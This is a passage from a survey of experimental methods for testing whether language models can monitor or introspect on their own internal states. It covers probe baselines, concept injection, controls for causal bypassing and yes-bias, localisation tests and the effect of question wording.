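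The best reply to this objection is to treat selectivity as a joint property of a probe and a set of activations. Hewitt and Liang present control tasks partly as a way to see how the two interact, and their comparison of ELMo's layers applies the same kind of probe to different activations. A control task addresses what matters in a study of self-monitoring, which is whether the probe could have reached its score on those activations by memorizing. The objection is much stronger against using selectivity to rank probing methods in general.

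Belinkov describes an alternative to control tasks by Pimentel and colleagues, who compare how much information the activations carry about a property before and after applying a function to them. Later researchers found the two methods nearly equivalent, both in theory and in experiments, so switching would probably not change much.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. Probes can do surprisingly well on one, because random weights still give each word its own vector and mix in some context. In the GPT-2 experiment, the linear probe on random weights predicted 38.8% of the real tags correctly, three times the majority baseline. The probe Rubin and colleagues trained to find the altered sentence also beat chance on an untrained model.

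A higher probe score on a trained model than on an untrained one shows that training contributed to the result. But training improves a model's representation of nearly everything in a text, including its topic and tone. If a probe for "the model is examining itself" scores 95% on the trained model and 60% on the untrained one, the difference could come from the trained model's better representation of the prompt's topic.

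Random comparisons are also useful when a researcher deletes the direction a probe has found to test whether the model uses it. Suppose a toy activation is (1, 1) for "yes" and (−1, −1) for "no", and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a new probe can read the answer perfectly from the second number. Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one of them, the probe was 98.7% accurate before the deletion, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. A small change in the model's performance after such a deletion can't show that the model doesn't use the information, because the information is still there.

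Jiang then removed one direction after another, aiming to continue until no linear probe could beat chance, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the targeted removals lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random removals lowered it by less than 3%. Without the random comparison, a reader could not tell whether accuracy fell because the model lost the information or just because it lost so many directions.

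### Can a model predict labels made from its own activations?

An input-only predictor is a much harder baseline to beat, and it has changed how researchers interpret an influential experiment. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live signal from their own brain and learn to change it. The experiment included both reporting and control tasks, but the reporting task bears most directly on self-monitoring.

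They took first-person sentences about moral and immoral behaviour from the ETHICS dataset, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They ran each sentence through a language model, averaged the residual stream over the sentence's tokens at one layer, and projected the average onto a chosen direction. Sentences with high projections were labelled 1 and those with low projections 0. In the toy model, with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a cutoff of 1.5, a sentence that averages (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2 and is labelled 1, while one that averages (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1.0 and is labelled 0. They then gave the language model a series of labelled sentences, without explaining what the labels meant, and asked it to label a new sentence.

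They trained a linear probe to separate moral from immoral sentences and used its direction. They also used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Component 1 captures the most variation, and component 512 captures very little.

Li, Xiong and colleagues studied models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and give their main reporting results for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy improved with more labelled examples. It was most accurate on the moral direction, where accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and more accurate on early principal components than on late ones. Its accuracy stayed well below that of an ideal observer, a theoretical upper limit. In the final NeurIPS version of the paper, Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations.

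A model could predict the moral labels accurately without monitoring its activations, because it can read the sentences. If the moral direction agrees with ordinary moral judgment on 90% of sentences, a reader who notices that the cruel sentences get 0 and the kind ones get 1 will be right 90% of the time, without any information about activations. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't establish monitoring, even though the labels come from activations and, as Li, Xiong and colleagues note, the model has no access to the dataset's official moral labels, only to its own internal version of them. The principal components seem to avoid this problem, since most of them overlap little with the moral direction and have no obvious meaning.

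### What the words alone can predict

Singh and colleagues tested both kinds of direction, with separate controls, on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They followed the original procedure closely. They used 900 sentences to find the directions and another 600 for the prediction task. In each run they drew 500 of the 600, showed the model from 0 to 499 labelled examples, and asked it about the rest. They did 100 runs for the 8B model and 50 for the 70B model.

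For the moral direction, the researchers randomly permuted the moral labels before training the probe. The new labels still depend on each sentence's projection onto a direction in the model's activations, but they no longer line up with morality. A model that could read its own activations along any direction should have been able to predict these labels, but accuracy fell from well above chance to near the majority-class baseline. The same thing happened with Llama 70B and with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts very long prompts. The long prompts matter because a reviewer had asked for a test with at least as many examples as the activations have dimensions, and the Llama models could not take in that many.

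A model could have some access to its activations and still do badly on this control. Li, Xiong and colleagues had already found that models are worse at reporting directions with little variation, and an arbitrary direction may well have little. The drop in accuracy fits the idea that the model was judging the sentences, but it does not show that the model has no access to its activations.

The control for the principal components avoids this difficulty because it leaves the labels unchanged. Singh and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each sentence's tokens, which are the vectors the model looks up before its first attention step. They call this layer 0. They then trained a linear probe on the average to predict the labels that came from component 1 at each of the model's layers. Averaging loses even the order of the words, so the probe receives the same input for "the dog bit the man"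 and "the man bit the dog".

The probe matched or beat the model's own predictions when both had 100 to 400 examples. With Llama 70B, the probe predicted the labels almost perfectly. Component 1 may have no obvious name, but it evidently tracks something about which words a sentence contains. Singh and colleagues report similar results for other components.

### Competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to test whether models can report the strength of their own beliefs. They gave models false statements followed by questions, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The correct answer is Paris, so the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

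To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied an activation from the model's run into a new prompt, "Sure, I will tell you about x", in place of x, and checked whether the answer appeared in the continuation. The dominance of a belief b in a generated answer g is the share of activations for which it did:

$$\text{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here |g| is the number of generated tokens, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if b appears in the continuation and 0 otherwise. A ten-token answer from an 80-layer model has 800 activations. If "Paris" appears in the continuation for 200 of them, its dominance is 0.25. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these values into three clusters, showed the model 30 examples with their cluster labels, and asked it to label new cases.

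Singh and colleagues gave a linear probe the embeddings of two names. In one version these were the subject and the false answer, and in the other, the correct and false answers. The probe's input included nothing else from the prompt, so it contained no sign of a conflict.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, correct answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, correct answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
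|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Each column gives the accuracy of predicting how dominant that answer was. The probe always did at least as well as the model, and for the correct answer on Gemma it scored 0.57 to the model's 0.48. When Singh and colleagues balanced the three clusters in the test set, so that chance was 0.33, the largest gap was for the false answer on Llama, where the probe scored 0.54 and the model 0.39. They suggest that the probe detects how common the names are. A model probably has firmer knowledge of names that appeared often in its training.

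The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from 450 examples and the model saw 30. The probe still shows that the labels can be worked out from the input. But showing that the model is worse at the task than an outsider would require training the probe on the same 30 examples, much as Singh and colleagues matched the numbers in the ETHICS experiment.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tried to rule out pattern matching by injecting a vector for the false answer into the model's activations, which shifted the model's reports towards that answer. They reason that if the model relied on superficial patterns in the text, changing its activations would have made no difference. But a language model does all its pattern matching with activations. Injecting a vector for "London", for example, may simply make the model respond as if London were more prominent in the text. Singh and colleagues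 make essentially the same argument. The intervention shows that the reports depend causally on the activations, which is true of any output of the model.

### How far the reanalysis goes

These results show that a model's accurate predictions do not establish privileged access, because a predictor that sees only averaged embeddings or two names can do as well. The model could still have used its internal states and reached the same answers that the words suggest. Singh and colleagues accept that another version of the task might meet the condition for privileged access.

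The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Li, Xiong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. They say its advantage is that the experimenter can choose exactly which internal process the model has to report. This does make the target precise, but the target may still be easy to guess from the text, in which case calling the task "metacognitive" overstates what the experiment shows.

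A better version of the task would separate the sentences that the input-only predictor gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose the predictor labels 400 of 500 sentences correctly. Two models each label 410 correctly, divided as follows:

| | Predictor right (400 sentences) | Predictor wrong (100 sentences) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 385 | 25 | 410 |
| Model B | 330 | 80 | 410 |

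The totals are the same, but Model A makes most of the same mistakes as the predictor. Model B correctly labels 80 of the 100 sentences whose words suggest the wrong label, so it must be using information that the predictor lacks. That information could come from the text, because averaging the embeddings discards word order and much of the meaning. The next step is to compare Model B with a predictor that processes text as well as Model B does.

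### The outside observer

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour using plausible theories of what causes such behaviour, which an onlooker could apply just as well. If so, their explanations should be no more accurate than the onlooker's. Singh and colleagues also cite Koriat's finding that people can judge how well they have memorized something from cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself.

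For a language model, the observer can be another model that receives the same prompt and examples. A self-report counts as evidence of privileged access only if it is more accurate than the observer's prediction. This test is stricter than comparing the model with a linear probe on its embeddings, because the observer can follow an argument and use general knowledge.

Binder and colleagues' models passed a test of this kind by predicting their own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the models for the task, so the result shows that training can produce this ability, which the models may not have had before. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could succeed by simulating itself. For example, a model asked whether the second letter of its answer to "What is the capital of France?" would be a vowel could work out "Paris"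 internally and look at the "a". Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access because an observer cannot be sure from the question alone what the model would answer. But the model only has to produce and inspect its answer, which involves no representation of its own processing.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to have random preferences. As a baseline, they asked versions of the models without the fine-tuning to state how much each attribute counted. These answers had almost no correlation with the fine-tuned models' preferences (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o mini). The fine-tuned models' own answers were far more accurate, with a correlation of 0.50 even for GPT-4o mini, so general knowledge of what people want from a condo or a refrigerator was not enough to report those preferences accurately.

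A model may beat one particular observer for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Some researchers train models to describe activations in words, and find that models describe their own activations better than those of other models. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a model already computes with its own activations, while another model would first have to learn how to translate them. A researcher should therefore try several observers and report the best one.

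The standard that Song and colleagues propose avoids this choice because it covers every process that needs no more computation than the self-report. The layer-0 probe needs far less. For each sentence, it averages some vectors and multiplies the result by a few thousand weights, while Llama 3.1 8B does billions of multiplications for every token. The model therefore clearly fails this standard if it only ties with the probe, and Singh and colleagues present their own results in these terms.

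*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies the idea to the tasks in which Li, Xiong and colleagues asked models to shift their own activations towards a given label. It argues that a third party could infer the target from the prompt, so a model could succeed by superficial means. It changes the task so that the target meets the privileged-access requirement. The results suggest that the earlier successes do not rule out superficial mechanisms. The study tests control, so it does not settle whether a model can report states that an observer cannot infer.

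The outcome of any such comparison also depends on whether the observer may run a copy of the model. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, an exact copy given the same prompt will compute the same activations and produce the same self-report, apart from small rounding differences. An observer with such a copy can therefore report a state that arises from the text alone as accurately as the model can. The model's report can be more accurate only if the experimenter puts something into its state that is not in the text, because a copy that receives only the text will not have it.

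## Tests that plant a known internal state

With contrasting prompts, a researcher knows what each text is about but not what state the model is in while it processes the text. If the model writes that it keeps thinking of the ocean, the researcher has no independent record to check that against. An experimenter who adds a vector for "ocean" to the activations can check the report, because they know which concept they added, at which layer and at which tokens. They can also run the same text without the vector. If the model reports an ocean with the vector and nothing without it, both reports are correct, and the words of the prompt can't explain the difference.

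Planting a state gives the experimenter a known ground truth, but it also interferes with the system that produces the answer. The interference alone may cause that answer, without any self-monitoring. Most of the controls below deal with this problem.

### Concept injection, step by step

In Lindsey's concept injection, the experimenter first extracts a vector by recording the activations for two texts that differ in one respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other. For example, subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters gives an "all caps" vector. For single words, later studies based on Lindsey's method take the activation for a request such as "Tell me about oceans" and subtract the average activation for many other words.

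The experimenter then adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, at a chosen strength. Lindsey started the injection just before the words "Trial 1" and continued it throughout the model's answer. A layer about two thirds of the way through the model generally worked best. Strengths are hard to compare between layers because the vectors change in length. In Gemma 3 27B, their length grows about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, according to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text. Many experimenters therefore set the strength relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer.

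The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. A trial counts as a success if the model says that it detects a thought and then names the right concept. The model has to report the detection first because, once it has written about the injected concept, such as the sea, it could work out the concept from its own text.

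Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's 2025 experiments, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and some other Claude models succeeded less often. Without an injection, Anthropic's production models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up the rest of their descriptions, such as the remark that a thought felt "overly intense".

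A single success rate combines the ability to detect an injection with the ability to name the injected concept. Suppose one model says "yes" on 40 of 100 injected trials and names the right concept on 20 of them, while another says "yes" on only 20 and names the right concept every time. Both score 20%, although the first detects more injections and the second names the ones it detects more accurately.

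### How an injection can produce the right answer by itself

Causal bypassing occurs when an intervention produces the expected self-report without relying on the model's recognition of its own state. This happens in Lindsey's "love" example, where the intervention pushes the model towards a word and so supplies the last word of the answer.

A model could pass both parts of a trial, saying "yes" and naming the concept, without recognizing the injection. The injection might make "yes" more likely whatever the question, and then make the concept's name more likely once the sentence calls for a noun. If the first effect produced a "yes" on 40% of trials and the second produced the name on half of those, the model would score 20% with no recognition.

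*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (September 2026) shows how easily the second part can happen. It tests Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which use a recurrent state to carry information forward from earlier text. The experimenters wrote the beginning of the answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought") and recorded only the model's prediction for the injected word. When they injected "lightning" during the question, that word rose from rank 18,967 to first in Mamba-3 and from 25,338 to first in Nemotron. The top prediction was right for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. Because the experimenters supplied the "yes", they do not claim that the models detected anything spontaneously.

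### Does an injection push every answer towards "yes"?

If an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, the model should also say "yes" more often to questions unrelated to injected thoughts. Godet tested this in *Introspection or confusion?* on the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. Godet asked either "Do you detect an injected thought?" or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" and injected the "all caps" vector at the last token. The model always denied detecting a thought without the vector, but sometimes said "yes" to both questions with it.

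Counting answers can hide such a push. Godet instead measured the logit difference, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The following invented numbers show an injection that adds exactly 5 to this difference for both questions:

| Question | Before | Chance of "yes" | After | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | −4 | 2% | +1 | 73% |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −10 | 0.005% | −5 | 0.7% |

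This model seems to detect injections if we look only at its answers, and it still answers correctly that the Earth is round, but the injection had the same effect on both questions. Lindsey asked unrelated questions as a control and reported no rise in "yes" answers, but Godet points out that the paper does not include the data and that answer rates could miss such a shift. In Mistral, the logit differences for the two questions rose together as Godet increased the injection strength, and they followed the same pattern across layers.

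Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or Entropy*, extended the comparison to 14 open models, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The score was the shift in the logit difference on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{detection}} - \Delta_{\text{factual}}$$

The average was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Results for individual models ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

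Sridharan proposes that injections shrink logit differences towards zero, so that a model favours its original answer less strongly. To test this, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and whether this was a control trial. A general push towards "yes" would strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, while shrinkage would weaken it. The averages for each model were mixed, and Sridharan isn't sure why. But when Sridharan plotted every question by its logit difference before the injection, large differences in both directions tended to move towards zero.

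But if injections work this way, Sridharan's score is hard to interpret. Suppose an injection halves every logit difference. The logit difference for the question about a flat Earth moves from −10 to −5, a shift of 5, and the one for the detection question moves from −4 to −2, a shift of 2. The score is 2 − 5 = −3. Now suppose the model also recognises the injection, which adds 3 to the detection question's logit difference and takes it to +1. The score is then 0, even though recognition changed the answer to "yes". A fairer control would use factual questions that start at the same logit difference as the detection question.

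The evidence from larger models is more favourable to detection. One reader of Godet's post ran similar tests on Gemma 2 27B. For some concepts, such as "logic", answers moved towards "yes" only on the detection question, while for others they did so on both questions. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general push towards "yes" in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, but they did find one for questions that sounded more like the original prompt. On 29% of coherent trials at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its "yes" rate for an injection into itself was higher than either, so a push towards "yes" explains part of the effect at that setting but probably not all of it.

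### Does the model know which thought it was?

Sridharan also tested whether the "yes" depends on the concept. The question named a concept, and the injected vector was either for that concept or for one of the five least similar to it. A model that could identify its injected thought should move towards "yes" much more when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference, so they seem to move towards "yes" in response to any kind of injection. A model could still detect that something had happened without knowing what, so this result is stronger evidence against identification than against detection.

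Lederman and Mahowald studied that possibility in detail. They injected 821 concepts at 15 layers in Qwen and eight in Llama. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, sorted the answers by whether they were coherent, whether they claimed a detection and whether they named the right concept.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
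| Correct concept, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False positives without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates cover only coherent answers, and Lederman and Mahowald included strengths at which as few as 5% of answers at some layers were coherent. The detection in Llama conflicts with the null result in *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*.

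When the models got the concept wrong, their guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the experimenters had injected. "Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. Qwen may simply treat it as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "name a word". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection does not depend on content. They argue that the models detect something unusual and then either make up what it was or name the right concept only because the injected vector is still pushing their output towards it.

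Wrong guesses alone can't establish this. A model that clearly identified the concept in some trials and not at all in others would also say "apple" when it failed, and its successes would not appear among the wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald's other experiments are better evidence because they change naming and detection separately. In one, they replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the injected concept, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. It caused no false positives in trials without an injection, so an odd word in the model's own reply was not enough to make it claim a detection.

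In another experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the question. Correct names became much rarer, but detection did not fall in the same way. Much of the naming in the original set-up therefore seems to come from the vector acting while the model writes its answer. In a reply to Sridharan's post, a researcher who had also switched off steering before the answer objected that the models could still identify concepts. But attention can still pick up altered information from the steered tokens, which could make the concept's name more likely without any recognition.

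*Did I See It or Think It?* separates several of these outcomes in a single answer. The model looks at a picture, names the main object in one word, answers "yes" or "no" to whether a thought was injected, and names the thought in one word. If the picture shows a laptop and the experimenters inject "airplane", the correct answer is "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". An answer that gives "airplane" as the object shows that the injected concept has leaked into the model's description of the picture. Gemma 3 27B named 147 of the 150 pictures correctly without injections, so such a mistake would otherwise be unusual.

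### Does the model detect an injection or an unusual state?

In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the state should be unusual but nobody has altered the activations. In this condition, they put a long series of instructions, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi", before the question. They used 32 concepts and reported the layer and strength at which each model did best.

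In the two-way version, the model could say only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not. The table gives the share of trials on which it claimed an injection:

| Model | Nothing changed | Vector injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often when the researchers had changed only the prompt. However, the instructions told the model to bring up the concept in every response, and the question asked for a concept only if the model reported an injection. Gemma may have claimed an injection because that answer let it mention the concept. The two-way version also has no option for "the prompt made me think of it".

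The three-way version fixes this second problem by adding that option. Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced Lindsey's effect in the two-way version, gave these answers with one of the two wordings that Singh and colleagues tried:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

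After an injection, Llama named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports track something unusual rather than interventions on its activations specifically. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse, choosing "injection" on about 30% of trials in both the injected and the prompt-only conditions. Qwen 2.5 72B answered "nothing" almost every time.

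However, the results for Llama 70B do not perfectly fit a general sensitivity to oddity. It reported any manipulation on 78% of injected trials, 45% of prompt-only trials and 34% of trials with no change. If it was detecting oddity, either the prompt changes did not make its state very odd or it was more sensitive to injections. When it reported a manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a prompt change. It therefore distinguished the two only weakly, and the results varied widely between concepts.

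The injection layer may also have made the task harder. With the other wording, Llama 70B did best with an injection at layer 2 of 80. A concept vector added so early probably resembles extra words in the input, so the model may well confuse it with a prompt. Injecting two thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey's injections worked best, would test his claim more closely. Singh and colleagues accept that even a model that passed the three-way test might have no second-order representation of its state.

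### Finding where the injection was

Asking where an injection took place avoids several of these problems. A general push towards "yes" can't lead the model to the correct sentence number, and neither can the injected concept, because the experimenter can add the same "ocean" vector to sentence 4 or sentence 7, and the vector has no built-in connection to either digit.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this kind in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, after finding that injections biased models towards answering "yes". Rubin and colleagues used a nine-sentence version of it, in which the model reached 89.6% at its best setting.

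In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou and colleagues added an option for no injection. They gave three smaller models ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. The figures below are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, which affected the results considerably:

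| Model | Right position after an injection | Right answer of "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The test favours the models because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a calibration round. False alarms were also much more common than in Lindsey's experiment. Llama named a position on 37% of the trials without an injection.

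Zou and colleagues also tested whether the model could locate the disturbance from its size alone. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance. Rubin and colleagues used random vectors in half of their trials and reported 89.6% accuracy overall, so their model must have been right on at least 79% of the random-vector trials, even if it was right on every concept-vector trial. The answer options may explain much of this difference. Zou's model could answer "none", and a model that does so often can score below chance, while Rubin's model had to choose a sentence. Rubin and colleagues also altered a whole sentence rather than a single token.

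Random vectors are an imperfect control. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that two vectors of the same length cause disturbances of the same size but can do different amounts of damage. Later layers may make no use of one direction and depend heavily on another. A better control might use random vectors that change the next-token probabilities as much as the concept vector does, measured by KL divergence.

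Disturbances that contain no concept can also be useful, because there is no concept to leak. Rubin and colleagues describe experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues, who applied dropout and random noise to the activations of OLMo models and asked the models where the disturbance was. The ability to locate it emerged during pretraining, before the models were trained to act as assistants. This result supports only the kind of detection that does not depend on content.

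Explicit training can improve detection further. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to notice steering, and the resulting model detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives, according to Singh and colleagues. The training may have created this ability, as it may have in the models that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned.

### What happens between the injection and the answer

Zou and colleagues found intermediate steps between an injection and the model's answer, which suggests that the injection does not act on the answer directly. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a run without an injection into a run with one, and the other way round. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported any position at all. In a later layer, one or two router heads affected which position it reported.

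Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs in an injected run made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location. When Zou and colleagues redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the model most often reported the new position, though this worked less well in Gemma. When they combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at a second position, the model usually reported the second position.

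Macar and colleagues had already described a two-stage process for Lindsey's original task. As Zou and colleagues summarize it, early "evidence carrier" features respond to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer of "no". Macar and colleagues found these features with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of the model, so the features may not exactly match what the model computes. They also used a language model to judge free-form answers. Zou and colleagues instead worked with the model's own attention heads and a fixed set of answers.

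Both accounts make the simplest kind of causal bypassing less likely, because the injection acts through identifiable steps that control whether the model reports anything, but they don't exclude a more elaborate kind. If a gate maintains "no" as the default answer, damage to the gate would also produce a "yes". The case for detection therefore depends on whether the early features respond specifically to injections or to almost any disruption.

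Zou and colleagues think that detecting an internal change can meet Lindsey's criteria for introspection, so they do not treat anomaly detection as an alternative to it. Singh and colleagues would still ask how a circuit that detects such changes differs from any other feature detector.

### What a probe finds and what the model reports

A planted state also lets researchers directly compare the information in the activations with the information in the model's report. In the trials by Rubin and colleagues, a linear probe could find the altered sentence long before the model could report it. The probe had learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples, so some of the gap may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the task.

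Rubin and colleagues also removed the question and the instructions. They altered one of nine sentences in three networks with random weights and trained a probe on a later, unaltered token. At strength 8, the probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. Attention spreads traces of a disturbance through the text even in an untrained network. They could not make the same comparison for trained networks because the probe scored unexpectedly well even without an injection, and they have not found out why.

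Ferrara also used linear probes to recover information about an intervention when the models' own reports were unreliable. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar gap between internal signals and reports without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token scores as if it were the last layer. When the model said it detected nothing, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell in the late layers. For unrelated questions, injections lowered the ratio. In some cases where the models deny detecting anything, the middle layers may therefore carry a signal that later layers suppress.

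Because of these gaps, a poor report does not show that the information is missing. The gaps also make a good report less impressive, because the location of an injection is easy to recover. A model that reports it may have learned to use one prominent trace without any broader ability to inspect its own computation. It may also be using a different trace from the one the probe found. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports of an internal signal relied on other information correlated with it.

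| Rival explanation | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The injection pushes every answer towards "yes" | Unrelated questions with the answer "no" | Explains the effect in Godet's small models; mixed across Sridharan's 14; little sign of it in the two largest |
| The vector supplies the concept's name | Stop the injection before the answer | Naming falls sharply, while detection largely survives |
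| The "yes" does not depend on the concept | Ask about a concept that the experimenter did not inject | No significant difference in any of 14 models |
| The model detects an injection but makes up the concept | Analyse wrong guesses; put the concept in an earlier reply | Mostly "apple" in Qwen; the earlier reply helps naming more than detection |
| The model reacts to anything unusual | Create the obsession through the prompt alone | Models often confuse the two, but the prompt also encourages them to name the concept |
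| The size of the disturbance is enough | Random vectors of the same length | Below chance when "none" is an option; at least 79% correct in Rubin's forced choice |
| A bias towards "yes" explains all detection | Ask which sentence or token changed | Well above chance in several models |

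## Question wording and answer format

Even when the experimenter has planted a state in the model, the wording of the question about it and the format of the answer can change the result. Psychologists call it a demand effect when people work out which answer a researcher hopes for and then give it. Language models could easily pick up the same habit, because they learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their answers.

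### How a prompt can produce the result it tests for

A prompt can supply the words a model uses to describe its own state. In one test by Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether a researcher had injected a thought about a word named in the question. In their example answer, the model reports "a slight increase in activity related to the concept of 'Satellites'". The question had already mentioned satellites, so the model could have written this without any access to its activations.

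A prompt can also presuppose a state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-Coder 32B that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. They had instead injected the concept into its activations. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, the model's accuracy was 84% with the fine-tuning description, compared with 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. Whenever the model answered "yes" to the fine-tuning question, it accepted a false explanation, because nobody had fine-tuned it.

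Any explanation of the task signals the wanted answer to some degree, which makes this problem harder to avoid. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven wordings on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. A wording that described injections as "strong associations" that might be "on the tip of your tongue" produced more false positives and fewer correct detections than the original. A bare question about whether the model noticed anything unusual also did worse on both measures, so removing the explanation is not necessarily safer. The original wording produced no false positives, and neither did a version that claimed a 20% injection rate and asked for caution, or one that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

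Finally, a prompt can trigger a trained denial. Chat models often learn to say that they have no thoughts or feelings, and they may say so regardless of their activations. Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. At a low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also fine-tuned five models to prefer answers that affirm internal states over answers that deny them. This raised detection in most models and kept false positives near zero. Training the models to write more emotionally mainly produced false positives.

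Even a detail that looks irrelevant, such as a trial number, can change a model's answers. Macar and colleagues varied the number in "Trial 1" from 1 to 10 to collect several answers to the same question. Some numbers outside that range cause false reports. With "Trial 30", for example, the model reliably claims to detect apples.

Here is how a researcher might turn a leading question into a more neutral one:

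| Step | Wording | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "You are a self-aware mind. Describe the echo you feel in your thoughts." | |
| 1 | "You are a self-aware mind. Describe the unusual thing you feel in your thoughts." | The word "echo", which the model could simply repeat |
| 2 | "You are a self-aware mind. Do you feel anything unusual in your thoughts?" | The assumption that there is something to describe |
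| 3 | "Is anything unusual in your current processing? Answer yes, no or cannot tell." | The description of the model, which points towards "yes", and the words "feel" and "thoughts", which may trigger a denial |

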